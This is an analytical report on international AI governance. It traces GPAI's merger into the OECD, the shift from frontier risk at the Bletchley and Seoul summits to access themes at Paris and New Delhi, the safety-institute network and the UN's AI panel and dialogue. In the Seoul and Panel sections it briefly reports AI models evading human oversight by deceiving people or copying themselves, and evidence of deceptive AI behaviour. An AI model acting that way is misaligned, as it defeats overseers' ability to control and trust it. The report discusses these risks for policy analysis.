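According to Brookings, the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that officials with formal mandates should make AI policy, in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. GPAI would supply technical tools to put that policy into practice. The OECD had adopted its AI principles in 2019, so these governments could argue that a second body to set norms was unnecessary.

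Many of the experts who joined believed they would make policy recommendations, and what France had said at Biarritz gave them some reason to. Even at the launch, Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that the new body would "draw up guidelines" on its four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

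Under its 2022 terms, GPAI decided most questions by a two-thirds majority, and the same majority of ministers could amend the terms. One reluctant government could no longer keep policy work out, so the decision rules can't explain why the limit lasted. Either most members were content with it or too few cared enough to challenge it.

### Two national centres

Canada and France liked the convenience of a secretariat at the OECD, but Brookings writes that they really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They set up one centre in Montréal, CEIMIA, and another in Paris at Inria, the French computer science institute. Montréal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Paris supported the other two. The OECD secretariat had no part in the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

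Other members felt that the two founders controlled everything, and organisations working on AI elsewhere had no clear way to contribute. The arrangement also made it hard to raise money, because a government can pay an international organisation far more easily than it can pay another government's research centre.

That helps to explain why GPAI struggled, but not why it did projects. The IPCC's working groups also depend on support units that individual governments host and largely pay for, and they still produce assessments. Unlike GPAI's members, the IPCC's members asked for assessments and set up a procedure for adopting them.

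### Voluntary money and volunteer experts

To attract members, GPAI's founders let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for high staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. It estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. It doesn't explain how it reached this estimate.

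GPAI's secretariat had much less money. Members were supposed to share its cost equally, and by 2024 each share was €54,000 a year. If all 29 members paid, that would come to about €1.6 million. The comparison is rough because Canada, France and later Japan funded the national centres separately.

The experts were unpaid, and GPAI expected each of them to give six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year. That is enough time to advise on a project but probably not enough to review a whole field of research, even for well-qualified experts. The group on responsible AI had 64 members in 2022, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from Anthropic and DeepMind.

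But the IPCC also relies on voluntary contributions and unpaid authors, so scarce money can't be the whole explanation. How GPAI raised money probably mattered more. Members and outside contributors could support a single approved project, much as donors earmark grants to UN agencies, but no comparable fund existed for assessments. When a significant contribution was made through the centres, one member's objection was enough to stop the collaboration.

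### What the projects did

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts prepared in 2022, describes the projects in detail. In one, the experts wanted to know whether the systems that choose which posts people see on social media move users towards terrorist and violent extremist material. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the companies hold the data. The experts proposed studies that would let companies report publicly on these effects without giving up users' personal data or their own trade secrets.

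The project gained support for pilots in two international forums that work against extremist content online, the Christchurch Call and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. But a study with a social media company was still on the list of plans for 2023. The project was one of GPAI's more contentious ones, since its results could have helped governments write laws on social media, so calling work "applied" evidently didn't keep it out of every political dispute.

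Another project tested privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use one another's data while keeping it confidential. It was a demonstration project, meant to give data owners and regulators confidence in the tools. By late 2022 the experts had chosen two uses, pandemic response and city transport, and had found a partner in Singapore's government. They planned the technical demonstrations for the following year.

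A third project looked at data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. The experts studied how a trust might help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people in Peru displaced by climate change. They published a review of existing trusts and then moved on to climate migration around Lake Chad. By then they had produced mostly studies, not a working institution.

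The costs are hard to establish. For example, the report mentions "significant funding from the United Kingdom" for a catalogue of data on reaching net-zero emissions but gives no amount. It also counts publications, partnerships and adopted plans under "impact", so it is hard to tell whether any policy or product changed.

### What the experts thought of their influence

The experts were dissatisfied with how little governments used their work. Their main priority for 2023 was the connection between experts and member governments, which they said "needs to be reviewed and strengthened in practical and meaningful ways". Governments had approved the work, but after two years the experts were still looking for governments to take it up. They asked each government to consider adopting a project, either by joining its steering group or by helping to expand it.

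The report also shows how unclear the mandate remained. In its foreword, the group's chair, Joanna Shields, wrote that GPAI's role to "set the standards" for AI had never been more important. Yet the terms that ministers approved that November ruled out developing norms. The experts also recommended that governments consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry, which was policy advice. Macron had encouraged something like this in 2021, when he told the experts that governments were counting on them and that it would then be "up to us to decide on collective rules".

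The same report described foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, as "very opaque" and "weakly controllable". It warned that they could be used for disinformation and fraud, and that companies were doing most of the research. An assessment panel might have made foundation models its main subject. GPAI's experts responded with a project on regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators let firms try out new technology under supervision. None of the projects proposed for 2023 was mainly about the models themselves.

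### Did the partnership lose its purpose?

The argument that the partnership fell short rests on comparing it with the original proposal. Canada and France wanted a body whose assessments would guide governments. Four years later, they had one that couldn't work on high-level policy and rarely used its power to assess. Brookings reports that experts were frustrated and that there was "a dearth of useful outputs". The partnership's success is easiest to demonstrate in diplomacy, as membership grew from 15 to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the new members.

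The other judgement is that practical tools were always GPAI's proper job, in a sensible division of labour with the OECD. The founding statement had left policy leadership to the OECD, which already had principles that more than 40 countries supported. A second policy body might have produced competing principles, and somebody had to work out how a small company or a city could apply the existing ones.

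That defence would be stronger if GPAI had supplied the tools. Brookings writes that the OECD "filled the vacuum" by producing a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, a way to track AI incidents and a collection of tools for problems such as biased training data. The OECD ended up doing much of the practical work as well as the policy work. But its policy papers, though useful, don't provide the regular scientific assessment in the original idea, which scientists would write and governments would agree to accept. For that task, the first judgement seems right.

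Brookings favours the OECD, praising its "proven track record" and predicting that the merger would solve GPAI's problems with structure, money and mission. Canadian or French officials might put more of the blame on governments that joined the partnership without wanting it to do much. But the experts also complained about the confused mandate and the weak link to governments, which supports Brookings on those points.

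### The merger

The arrangement for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new one failed that year, so members extended the old one by six months and set up a working group. The group gave members a choice between keeping GPAI's structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, and merging GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. Members chose the merger in March 2024 and completed it in New Delhi that July.

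The merger note (GPAI, 2024) gave policy work back to the partnership. A plenary of all members would discuss AI governance and approve "analysis, reports, guidance documents and frameworks". The experts joined the OECD's network of AI specialists, and a secretariat at the OECD took charge of drafting. The note did not include the IPCC's sentence or a plan for the experts to write an annual report.

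The centres lost their control over the experts' work. Each attends the plenary as an observer and has a seat on a steering group, which prepares decisions but can't make them. The centres can run their own projects under an "affiliated" brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but the common budget doesn't pay for these. GPAI effectively separated its policy work from its applied projects and put the policy work on regular funding.

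The merged partnership has a larger policy mandate than the old one, even though consensus rules should favour modest work. It decides by consensus, whereas the old one could vote. The mandate probably grew because the members weren't creating anything new. The OECD had been doing policy work for years, also by consensus, and its reports and guidance don't bind anyone.

### The partnership in 2026

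GPAI now has 46 member countries, plus the European Union. Malta and Saudi Arabia are the newest, according to GPAI (2026). The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets annual dues of €20,000 for countries that join, but OECD members pay through the organisation's core budget. The eight countries outside the OECD would therefore contribute only €160,000 a year in total. The partnership has exchanged a small and uncertain income of its own for a share of the OECD's more stable income.

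When ministers and senior officials met in New Delhi in February 2026, they chose mostly informational priorities. They wanted better tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, more entries in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a toolkit to help governments plan their AI policies. They also asked for further analysis of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. In September, the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) drew on interviews with organisations to examine how they use and govern such agents.

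The work closest to rule-setting concerns the Hiroshima code of conduct, voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI that the G7 launched in 2023. At the G7's request, the OECD built a system through which companies and other organisations publish reports on how they manage risks. It received 25 reports in 2025. After a simpler version came out in May 2026, another 31 arrived between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The reports make it easier to compare developers, but each organisation decides whether to take part and describes its own conduct.

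The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo continue the applied work. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, they are supporting nine associated projects in 2026. In one, which opened applications for a third group of teams in 2025, experienced mentors help teams put responsible AI into practice. Other projects connect laboratories that study AI at work, develop datasets and models for different languages and cultures, and help governments share data.

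The merger note envisaged a statement or declaration from ministers each year. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists none after the one ministers adopted in Belgrade in December 2024. The February 2026 meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, which doesn't commit the other governments to anything.

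## Have the AI summits and the UN's AI forums moved away from frontier risk?

The Global Partnership on AI did little work on the most capable AI models. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on them at Bletchley Park, and governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no charter, and each host largely sets the agenda. The texts that governments endorsed at the end of each meeting are therefore the best record of what they were willing to do. In 2025 the UN added a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, both with written mandates.

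### What governments endorsed

| Summit | Endorsed by | Severe risk from frontier AI | Main undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Possible "catastrophic" harm | Study the risks together, develop national policies, meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Weapons and loss of human oversight | Try to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
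| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Not mentioned | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | Not mentioned | Continued cooperation on voluntary tools and principles |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the broadest warning. The signatories, including China and the United States, saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and systems that people might fail to control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies, though each country could choose its own approach. They also welcomed help for developing countries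 to build AI skills, so capacity-building was part of the summits from the start.

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts from the second summit. The ministers' statement is more specific than anything from Bletchley. It names two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

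A threshold of this kind could have become the basis for a rule. For example, governments could have required developers to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once it gave an untrained person serious help in making a pathogen. The pledge was the most specific text, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as the summit's closing achievement. But China, one of the two leading AI powers, attended the ministers' meeting without joining the agreement, although it had signed at Bletchley, according to MLex (2024).

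Companies made a similar promise at Seoul, where 16 of them, including firms from China and the Middle East, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

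In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They offered no thresholds and didn't explain what had happened to the proposals. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's effects on the integrity of information. Nine countries launched a platform to fund and support public-interest AI projects, including technical assistance and capacity-building. Others would study AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

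This is the clearest narrowing in the series. Ministers had set a deadline for a contentious task, but when it came, their governments endorsed a text about other things. There is no sign, though, that anybody formally traded the thresholds for the projects. The change may reflect France's own priorities as host and the fact that the number of governments had roughly doubled.

### Checking the claims about New Delhi

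The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) claims that the New Delhi declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". This is correct, and the text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not use "frontier" either. The closest it comes to these topics is a short section on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security, technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

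The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments mostly "take note" of things that others can choose to use, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications, and a playbook on training workers. The "Trusted AI Commons" gathers tools and benchmarks for making AI systems trustworthy. Some of these tools might help detect a dangerous capability, but no government or company has to use them.

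The summits' focus changed sharply between Seoul and Paris, so CEPA is less convincing when it describes a gradual shift that began at Seoul. Innovation and inclusion joined safety as official themes at Seoul, but the ministers there also wrote the series' most detailed passages on severe risk.

CEPA's count of 91 endorsing countries is also slightly wrong, because the final 91 endorsers are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. On 21 February 2026 India announced 88 endorsers, which the minister responsible broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, which brought the total to 91. An Indian embassy's copy lists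 89 endorsers because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

The Wire reported that 61 countries backed the Paris statement, but the list published with the statement contains only 57 different countries and includes Estonia twice. The 61st entry is the European Commission, so the reported figure may include organisations.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Most of the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 were therefore willing to sign a text that left it out, so growth in membership probably doesn't fully explain the milder language. They gave up little by signing, because the declaration didn't withdraw the earlier warning or prevent anyone from acting on it.

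### Why the United States refused Paris and endorsed New Delhi

The Paris statement had almost nothing on severe risk, yet the United States refused to sign it, while China signed. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that Vice President J.D. Vance objected in his speech there that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, that AI must remain free from ideological bias, and that governments should not stop adults from reading opinions that governments consider misinformation. He also warned against relying on technology from authoritarian states.

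Vance did not go through the statement line by line, but several passages fit his complaints. In it, governments promised to address risks to information integrity, to avoid concentration in the AI market and to support coordination in "international governance". They also reaffirmed the plan for a UN panel and dialogue, and mentioned gender equality and human rights. None of this is in the New Delhi text, in which governments instead promise cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". Dropping frontier risk was evidently not enough to win American support, so governments also had to say less about international governance.

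Britain gave different reasons. A spokesman for the prime minister said that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions" on national security. Britain was therefore asking for a stronger statement, while the United States wanted a weaker one. But Britain later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covers national security even more thinly, so either the government had lowered its expectations or it had other reasons that it did not state.

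The Trump administration did not soften its position between the two summits. Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He had said much the same at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He welcomed the changes in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

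Kratsios did not explain why the United States endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington could accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing international rules and new governance bodies. MeriTalk notes that the language on industry-led measures matched the administration's own policy. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the timing. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so diplomats had settled the voluntary wording before the leaders arrived. The draft doesn't show who had asked for that wording.

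The United States also had AI systems to sell. Kratsios offered developing countries financing to buy them and volunteers from a new "Tech Corps" to help install them. This resembles the old bargain in which owners of a technology offer help and avoid obligations, except that Washington offered the help directly and didn't need an international body to provide it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

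The most technical part of the Bletchley agenda passed to government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first of these around the time of the 2023 summit, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. At Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a statement of intent to link the institutes in a network. The leaders wanted the institutes to make their testing methods compatible, share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and create joint evaluations.

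The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, so the network has never included every country with leading AI developers.

Members have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on academic knowledge, performance in different languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. A second exercise in 2025 compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Later that year members tested AI agents, with Singapore leading work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading work on cybersecurity. The tests were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so that different institutes would get comparable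 results from the same model.

A common threshold is of little use until the institutes agree on how to test for it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success would report about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If governments had set a threshold of 50%, the model would pass in one country and fail in the other.

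Several AI bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening the network.

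These names are poor evidence of what the bodies do. The British government said that its institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's focus towards frontier risk. The network's new name is more ambiguous, since members can measure a model's ability to help with a weapon or its ability to answer questions in Korean.

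Measurement was part of the original task. At Bletchley, governments asked for evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and more public-sector scientific research, and at Seoul, leaders founded the network to advance "the science of AI safety". They never gave it the power to set limits or approve models. By that standard, the institutes are doing what governments asked, and their work hasn't replaced an earlier, harder mandate.

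Ministers at Seoul planned both to improve testing and to identify risk thresholds, but at Paris they retreated from the thresholds and continued the work on testing. A joint test can now show that a model has a dangerous ability without obliging any government to respond. But some members can already use the results at home. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks.

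The network's choice of tests will be a better guide than its name to whether it has moved away from frontier risk. If members keep testing for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and publish the results, they will be doing the difficult part of the Bletchley agenda. If they mostly compare models across languages and write testing guides, the network will look more like the applied projects of other technology bodies. The joint tests so far include some of each.

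### What the UN allowed its panel and dialogue to do

The UN's AI forums began with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly created the two bodies planned in the Compact on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. Neither body may deal with military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous uses of the technology.

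The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes one summary report a year and may also publish thematic briefs. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the same limit the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) observes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

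Under an early text from February 2025 (United Nations, 2025), the Panel would have produced regular assessments of AI's "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" to inform policy decisions. The final resolution is somewhat narrower. It doesn't list capabilities separately and sets the output at one annual report. These are small losses, because a panel can hardly assess the risks without examining what the models can do. Governments kept the assessment of risks, which had been the contentious part of the proposal.

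The Panel's co-chairs present its report at the Global Dialogue and answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but governments don't approve the report. This protects the scientists from the line-by-line negotiations that weaken some IPCC summaries. It also makes the report easier for governments to ignore or dispute, because they haven't accepted its findings.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a much softer mandate. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and lets governments, companies and others discuss cooperation and share best practices. The Assembly linked the Dialogue's purpose to sustainable development and to closing digital divides. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of seven listed topics, which also include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. Each meeting's two co-chairs write its closing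 summary, so governments don't have to agree on every line.

Money also limits both bodies. The secretariat must work within existing UN resources, which have been shrinking, and the Assembly encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, which donors must make public. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its session beginning in September 2027, which gives their opponents an early chance to weaken them.

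### How states voted on the scientists

Consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, approving the Secretary-General's list of 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia, and European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour.

The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, objected to a "nontransparent" selection process and told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She worried about the influence of authoritarian governments. But the resolution gave the Panel no authority over anybody and forbade it to prescribe policy. Washington may have feared that an official UN assessment would strengthen later demands for rules.

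The vote also shows that a state can be essential to one kind of work but not another. An agreement to limit frontier models would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The Panel's forty scientists can review published research without American consent, so the majority lost much less by outvoting the United States than it would have in a treaty negotiation. The Panel may still have trouble with questions that depend on companies' unpublished data.

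### The Panel's warning

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly had appointed it. The *Preliminary Report* (United Nations, 2026) gives as its central warning that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need good evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait for that evidence to become conclusive. The report finds that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability "to measure or govern them", which supports the case for the institutes' work on measurement.

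Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, gave a starker warning at the launch. According to UN News, he pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not currently guarantee against catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, attributed the warning to the Panel as a whole. The warning did not include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Even so, a body created by the General Assembly was again discussing the kind of harm that governments had named at Bletchley and left out at Paris and New Delhi.

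The Panel's seven subjects also include health, education, the economy, the environment, human rights and children's safety. A mandate this broad could reduce frontier risk to one chapter among many. That hasn't happened in the first report, perhaps partly because of Bengio's leadership. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, so the two warnings are not fully independent.

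The Safety Report is good evidence that the summits' scientific work survived. It focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Bengio presented the 2026 edition in New Delhi. Brookings notes that it discusses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes a specified precaution if a model reaches a specified level of ability. The scientists were therefore still working on the question that ministers had raised at Seoul, although the declaration that governments adopted at the New Delhi summit left it out.

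The UN Security Council has also kept discussing the subject. It first debated AI in July 2023 and debated it again in December 2024 and September 2025, when Bengio was one of the expert speakers. The Council can discuss the military uses that the Panel and the Dialogue have to avoid. Its decisions can also bind every UN member, but none of these debates led to one, and the United States and China each have a veto.

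### What governments wanted to discuss in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the Panel's report. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives attendance as more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. By either count, it was far more inclusive than Bletchley.

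Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including academics, companies and civil society, put safety first. This is some of the best evidence on why intergovernmental texts favour capacity-building, because governments expressed the preference before anyone had negotiated a text. But respondents chose to take part and could select several priorities, so a low rank for safety doesn't mean governments opposed work on it.

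"Safety" also meant different things to different people, so someone could support it and still oppose concentrating on frontier models. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) included safe and trustworthy AI among its priorities, but asked the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" of past summits and consider harms that people in poorer countries already experience, such as exploitation of the workers who label data and online violence against women.

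The Dialogue didn't avoid severe risk. It opened with the Panel's report, and one of its four main themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The recording of the session on that theme, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts almost three hours. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants acknowledged that AI's capabilities are outpacing the methods for managing its risks. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the co-chairs, called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", according to IT-Online (2026). He hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter.

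The co-chairs' summary, which appeared in September, was more modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the need to close divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

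The co-chairs' list of points on which participants were converging does not include severe risk from frontier models. This is weaker evidence of retreat than it looks, because governments could have discussed catastrophic harm at length and still disagreed about what to do. But later negotiators are likely to build on the points of convergence, so a subject that never makes the list may gradually drop out of the work.

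The legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, writing for EJIL: Talk!, compared the statements delegations submitted and found even less agreement than the co-chairs did. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, but the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Participants often called for coordination but said very little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

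The scholars thought one recurring theme "could actually deliver some commitments": universal access to AI technology, together with governments' ability to set conditions on it. This theme suits the UN's development work, and both rich and poor countries can support it. The law of the least ambitious programme would predict this outcome in a forum that includes nearly every state.

### When access is the main issue

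Developing countries have asked for technology since the code-of-conduct negotiations of the 1970s, so access is not a diversion that powerful governments invented to avoid talking about danger. Most of these countries currently lack computing power, data and trained people. A health ministry that can't afford a useful diagnostic system is already worse off for it, and it has almost no influence over how an American or Chinese company trains its next model.

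Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, gave another reason for the change of subject. He told Transformer (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, 2026) that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park", and that over two years "the worst has not come true". He also said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion. Because the models keep changing, the past two years are weak evidence that the next two will be safe. Five months later, the Panel warned in its report against waiting until the evidence was clear.

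Lucia Velasco, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, doubts that a forum open to every country could do the work on frontier risk. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that develops no frontier systems, and has proposed a smaller group for that purpose. On this view, broad forums are right to concentrate on access, provided that another forum takes on frontier risk. That would be a good division of labour if the second forum existed. The network of institutes does part of the testing, but no group of governments has taken over the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds.

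Countries without frontier developers still have a stake in that work. A pandemic or a cyberattack that began with a misused model could easily reach them, and they would have fewer resources to respond. Their preference for access probably has more to do with what they think they can get than with indifference to severe risk. Access can also help with safety if it includes the skills to test a model before a government buys it.

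Child safety fits the idea of a retreat even less well. It attracts wider support than limits on frontier models, but it can lead to demanding rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes 2026 G7 commitments on age-appropriate design of AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. The members also wanted to align their national rules more closely. Companies would have to change their products to meet such rules, so a forum that moves from frontier risk to child safety can still be setting rules rather than producing toolkits.

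The May 2027 Dialogue will be a harder test of governments' priorities. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it for 3 and 4 May in New York, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea as co-chairs. Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which their predecessors did not have to do. Those understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Panel will have published its next report by then, so governments will have two assessments from scientists they appointed when they decide whether to leave severe risk out of the text.

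## What has kept other bodies on a contentious mandate, and could a forum on frontier AI copy it?

Supporters of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI can argue that its work on access and skills will make harder agreements possible later. According to functionalism, an older theory of international cooperation, governments that work together on practical tasks learn to trust one another and gradually accept shared authority.

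### Do projects lead to shared authority?

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set out the theory in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought plans for a world federation would fail because they required governments to give up too much sovereignty at once. He proposed separate agencies for separate needs, such as railways, shipping or disease control, each with only the powers it needed for its task. Governments could then hand over a little authority at a time without arguing about who was sovereign. As people came to depend on the agencies, war would become harder to start.

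The American political scientist Ernst Haas kept the gradual approach but doubted that technical work could stay clear of politics. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries ran a common market in those industries. He argued that cooperation in one area creates problems that only further cooperation can solve, a process known as "spillover". A common market in coal, for example, works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal. But spillover required companies, unions and parties to decide that they would gain from it, and officials in the new institution to encourage them. Haas later lost confidence in the theory and in 1975 called it obsolescent.

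His main case, the Coal and Steel Community, supports toolkits less than it seems to. Although its subject was narrow, the Community had a High Authority from the start that could issue binding decisions and fine companies. A typical pilot project gives nobody any power.

Critics of applied projects fear that they use up the attention and money a contentious mandate needs, the opposite of spillover. Earmarked projects can drain an agency's core budget. Political attention is also limited, and a minister who has just announced a training fund has less reason to spend another year negotiating a treaty. Officials who run projects in a country may also hesitate to accuse its government of breaking a rule.

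Functionalists expect harder powers to grow out of successful projects, while their critics expect rule-setting to shrink as projects expand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a good test because it has both promoted nuclear technology and checked its use for almost seventy years.

### From a failed plan to a modest agency

In March 1946, an American government committee proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear operations, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. The advisers who drafted the plan, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not trust inspection alone, because a government that ran its own plants could use them to make weapons.

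Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishment for violators that no state could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's plan at the end of the year by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect without Soviet support, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

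President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Its early work was mostly what Mitrany would have recommended. It trained scientists, sent mobile laboratories to developing countries and advised on using radioactive materials in hospitals and on farms.

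But the founders had also written inspections into the statute. Inspectors could visit sites and examine records where the agency had supplied a project or the countries involved had asked for checks. Few such cases arose in the early years because the United States and other suppliers usually preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, on their own terms. For the same reason, the agency never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had described. India objected that inspections would apply to countries that bought technology but not to those with bombs, and the Soviet Union at first made a similar objection.

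Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet draw on the nuclear case in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI. They say that sharing technical knowledge at the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful nuclear technology drew attention to nuclear safety and led to an international forum in the middle of the Cold War. The claim about the forum is doubtful because the UN General Assembly had already endorsed the creation of an international atomic energy agency in December 1954, in the same resolution that called the conference. Geneva may have helped to make the agency acceptable, but governments had chosen to create it before the conference met.

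### Why nuclear inspections grew

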